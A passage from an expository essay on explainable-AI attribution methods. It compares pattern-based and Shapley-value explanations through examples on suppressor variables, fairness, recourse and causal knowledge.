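Interventional values or gradient times input would show in advance that the output depends on x₂, but not whether x₂ is a suppressor or an informative feature. Either kind can cause errors when the data change, so these methods help in deciding which inputs to monitor, but they don't identify which relationship is likely to stop holding.

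Patterns can help with monitoring if someone recomputes them after deployment. The pattern computed from the model's outputs is (1, 0) on the training data and (2/3, 1/3) with the new thermometer, which shows that x₂ now affects the output. This check needs no labels. A pattern computed from the true temperatures would still be zero for x₂, so it would not reveal the problem.

A suppressor that disappears is less of a problem than one whose relationship to the other features changes. If the thermometer becomes accurate and someone sets x₂ to 0, the model's output is still correct. Clark and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their watermark experiment. Networks trained on photographs with watermarks equally common in both classes were just as accurate on photographs without watermarks, so "correcting" such a network would be unnecessary and might make it less accurate. But their tests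 changed only how often the watermark appeared in each class, not how it altered the pixels underneath. They acknowledge that a change in a suppressor's distribution can also make a model fail on new data.

### Do patterns still describe the model?

PatternLocal fits its patterns to the surrogate's outputs, and PatternAttribution fits them to the outputs of the network's neurons. Gjølbye and colleagues write that fitting the patterns to the true label instead would "explain the task, not the model". This is their reply to the possible objection that pattern-based methods describe the data rather than the model.

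To see how far this reply succeeds, compare the model that corrects the thermometer with one that simply outputs x₁. Let y and x₂ have a variance of 1:

| | Corrects the reading: x₁ + x₂ | Outputs the reading: x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Pattern from the true label | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Pattern from the model's output | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5) |
| PatternAttribution's shares, w ⊙ a | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

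The pattern from the output does distinguish the two models, and its value of −0.5 correctly shows that the thermometer's error affects the second model's output. But x₂ gets zero from the model that uses it and a nonzero value from the model that ignores it, the reverse of what most users would expect. The value of −0.5 also violates the SAP, because x₂ is independent of the temperature. Regressing on the output therefore ensures the SAP only when the model is accurate enough, and Haufe and colleagues claim the property for these methods only under certain conditions.

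PatternAttribution gives both models the same shares because it multiplies the −0.5 by a weight of zero. In other cases, multiplying by the weights helps distinguish the models. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, the models x₁, x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂ produce identical outputs, so the pattern is (1, 1) for all three. PatternAttribution's shares are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1).

The reply is therefore right that these methods describe the model and not just the task. But they describe how the model's outputs vary across the data, which isn't enough to predict what happens when someone changes a single entry.

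### Matching the reference to the purpose

Since each reference answers a different question, the purpose of the explanation should determine which one to use:

| Purpose | Question | Suitable reference |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Which entries affect the output? | The same input with some entries replaced |
| Scientific discovery | Which features vary with the target? | An input with the same noise but no signal |
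| Fairness of the procedure | Does the model use a protected attribute? | The same person with a different entry for it |
| Fairness of the results | Does the output vary with the attribute? | Typical members of other groups |
| Recourse | What could a person change to get a different decision? | A situation the person could really reach |

For debugging, Sarpong and Commey recommend interventional values. A developer looking for shortcuts also needs to know whether a feature is associated with the target, because a model that removes a watermark's influence needs no repair. Clark and colleagues cite Weichwald and colleagues (2015) for the idea of combining a model that uses all the features with separate tests of each feature. A feature that affects the output is informative if it is also associated with the target, and may be a suppressor if it is not. Using both results is more useful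 than relying on a single score, which either hides the suppressor or makes it look informative.

**Scientific discovery.** Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to select only a few from each group of correlated features. Ranking the genes by observational values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, because observational values credit correlated genes that the Lasso left out. Observational values therefore help when several genes carry the same information, but they don't exclude suppressors, so a researcher should still test each candidate's association with the response.

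Suppose an aptitude test underestimates the ability of non-native speakers, and a hiring model adds points to correct for this. The model's output is independent of a person's native language only because the model uses that information. An interventional map would highlight native language in this model but give it a score of zero in a model that ignores it and so passes on the test's bias. Haufe and colleagues therefore warn against treating a high score on a protected attribute as evidence of discrimination. Clark and colleagues add that it may be desirable for a model to use race or sex solely to remove their influence on predictions of reoffending.

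Observational values can reveal bias in the model that ignores the attribute. Chen and colleagues showed this kind of effect in a model that predicted whether people would die within five years. Body mass index was not an input, but it received a nonzero observational value because it correlated with some of the inputs. Chen and colleagues note that simply analyzing correlations could also find such proxies. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates both kinds of Shapley value for an income prediction task. Both are relevant because one rule might forbid using the attribute and another might forbid unequal results.

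Chen and colleagues also trained a model to predict loan defaults, and simulated applicants who tried to lower their predicted risk by setting up to ten features to their average values, starting with those with the highest Shapley values. The risk fell much faster when the features were chosen by interventional Shapley values. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is the amount the prediction (here the log odds of default) would fall if the feature were set to its average.

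The experiment shows which entries affect the prediction, but real applicants can't always change one feature without affecting others. In the thermometer example, changing the entry for x₂ changes the output, but changing the thermometer's actual error does not. A lower predicted risk also doesn't mean that the applicant is less likely to default. Haufe and colleagues note that treating a symptom may make a model's prediction more favorable without curing the disease.

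### Questions that need causal knowledge

Even complete knowledge of the data and the model may not reveal whether a feature is a suppressor. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each 1 or −1, every combination is equally common, and the target is y = x₁x₂. These data could come from two switches that control a lamp, which is on (y = 1) when both switches are in the same position. They could also come from a cipher that multiplies a message y by a random key x₂ and transmits the result as x₁. In the cipher, x₂ is noise that the model needs to remove, while in the lamp circuit it is a cause of the target. Since the data and the best model are the same in both cases, no method that uses only these can give x₂ a score of zero for the cipher and a nonzero score for the lamp.

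The SAP is also too strict here, as it was for the XOR images, because it would give both switches a score of zero. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, acknowledge that testing features one at a time is not enough. (They illustrate this with a product of features that are 0 or 1, but there it fails, because a single 0 already determines the product.)

Their solution is a version of Shapley values that requires a causal diagram. When measuring a feature's importance, it treats the other known features as if an experimenter had set them rather than observed them. In the cipher, a transmitted value set by an experimenter reveals nothing about the message, even with the key, so the key gets zero credit. The transmitted value still gets credit, because someone who knows the key can recover the message from it. In the lamp example, both switches get credit.

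Martin and Haufe's main example is a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Both diabetes and the carbohydrates in the breakfast raise blood glucose. By their formula, a glucose reading of 125 means a 96% probability of diabetes if the carbohydrate intake was 20, but only 3% if it was 60. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative score, as if it protected against diabetes. The causal version gives breakfast a score of zero and attributes its usefulness to the glucose reading. But its scores no longer have to sum to the difference between the prediction and the average, and they describe how the features relate to diabetes rather than how a particular trained model works.

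Satisfying the SAP doesn't prevent this kind of mistake either. In another simulation, a high BMI was associated with a higher risk of diabetes, but ordinary Shapley values gave it a negative score because the other features included two measures of blood sugar. The causal version gave it a positive score. A score of either sign satisfies the SAP because BMI is associated with diabetes.

We also need causal knowledge to decide whether a shortcut is harmful. Clark and colleagues describe a genetic condition that causes both the symptoms doctors use for a diagnosis and visible changes in medical images. A model that predicts the diagnosis from the images relies on a confounded association, but the association may be stable enough to work for new patients. A photographer's watermark is less reliable because the photographer can start taking pictures of something else, but an attribution map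 can't distinguish the two cases.

The causal diagram usually has to come from experts or further experiments, although algorithms can recover it under restrictive assumptions. Martin and Haufe used such an algorithm on simulated linear data with eight features and a target. The computation their method needs grows quickly with the number of features, because it considers every combination of them. Like PatternLocal, it can't be applied directly to ordinary photographs, where a pixel has no fixed meaning.
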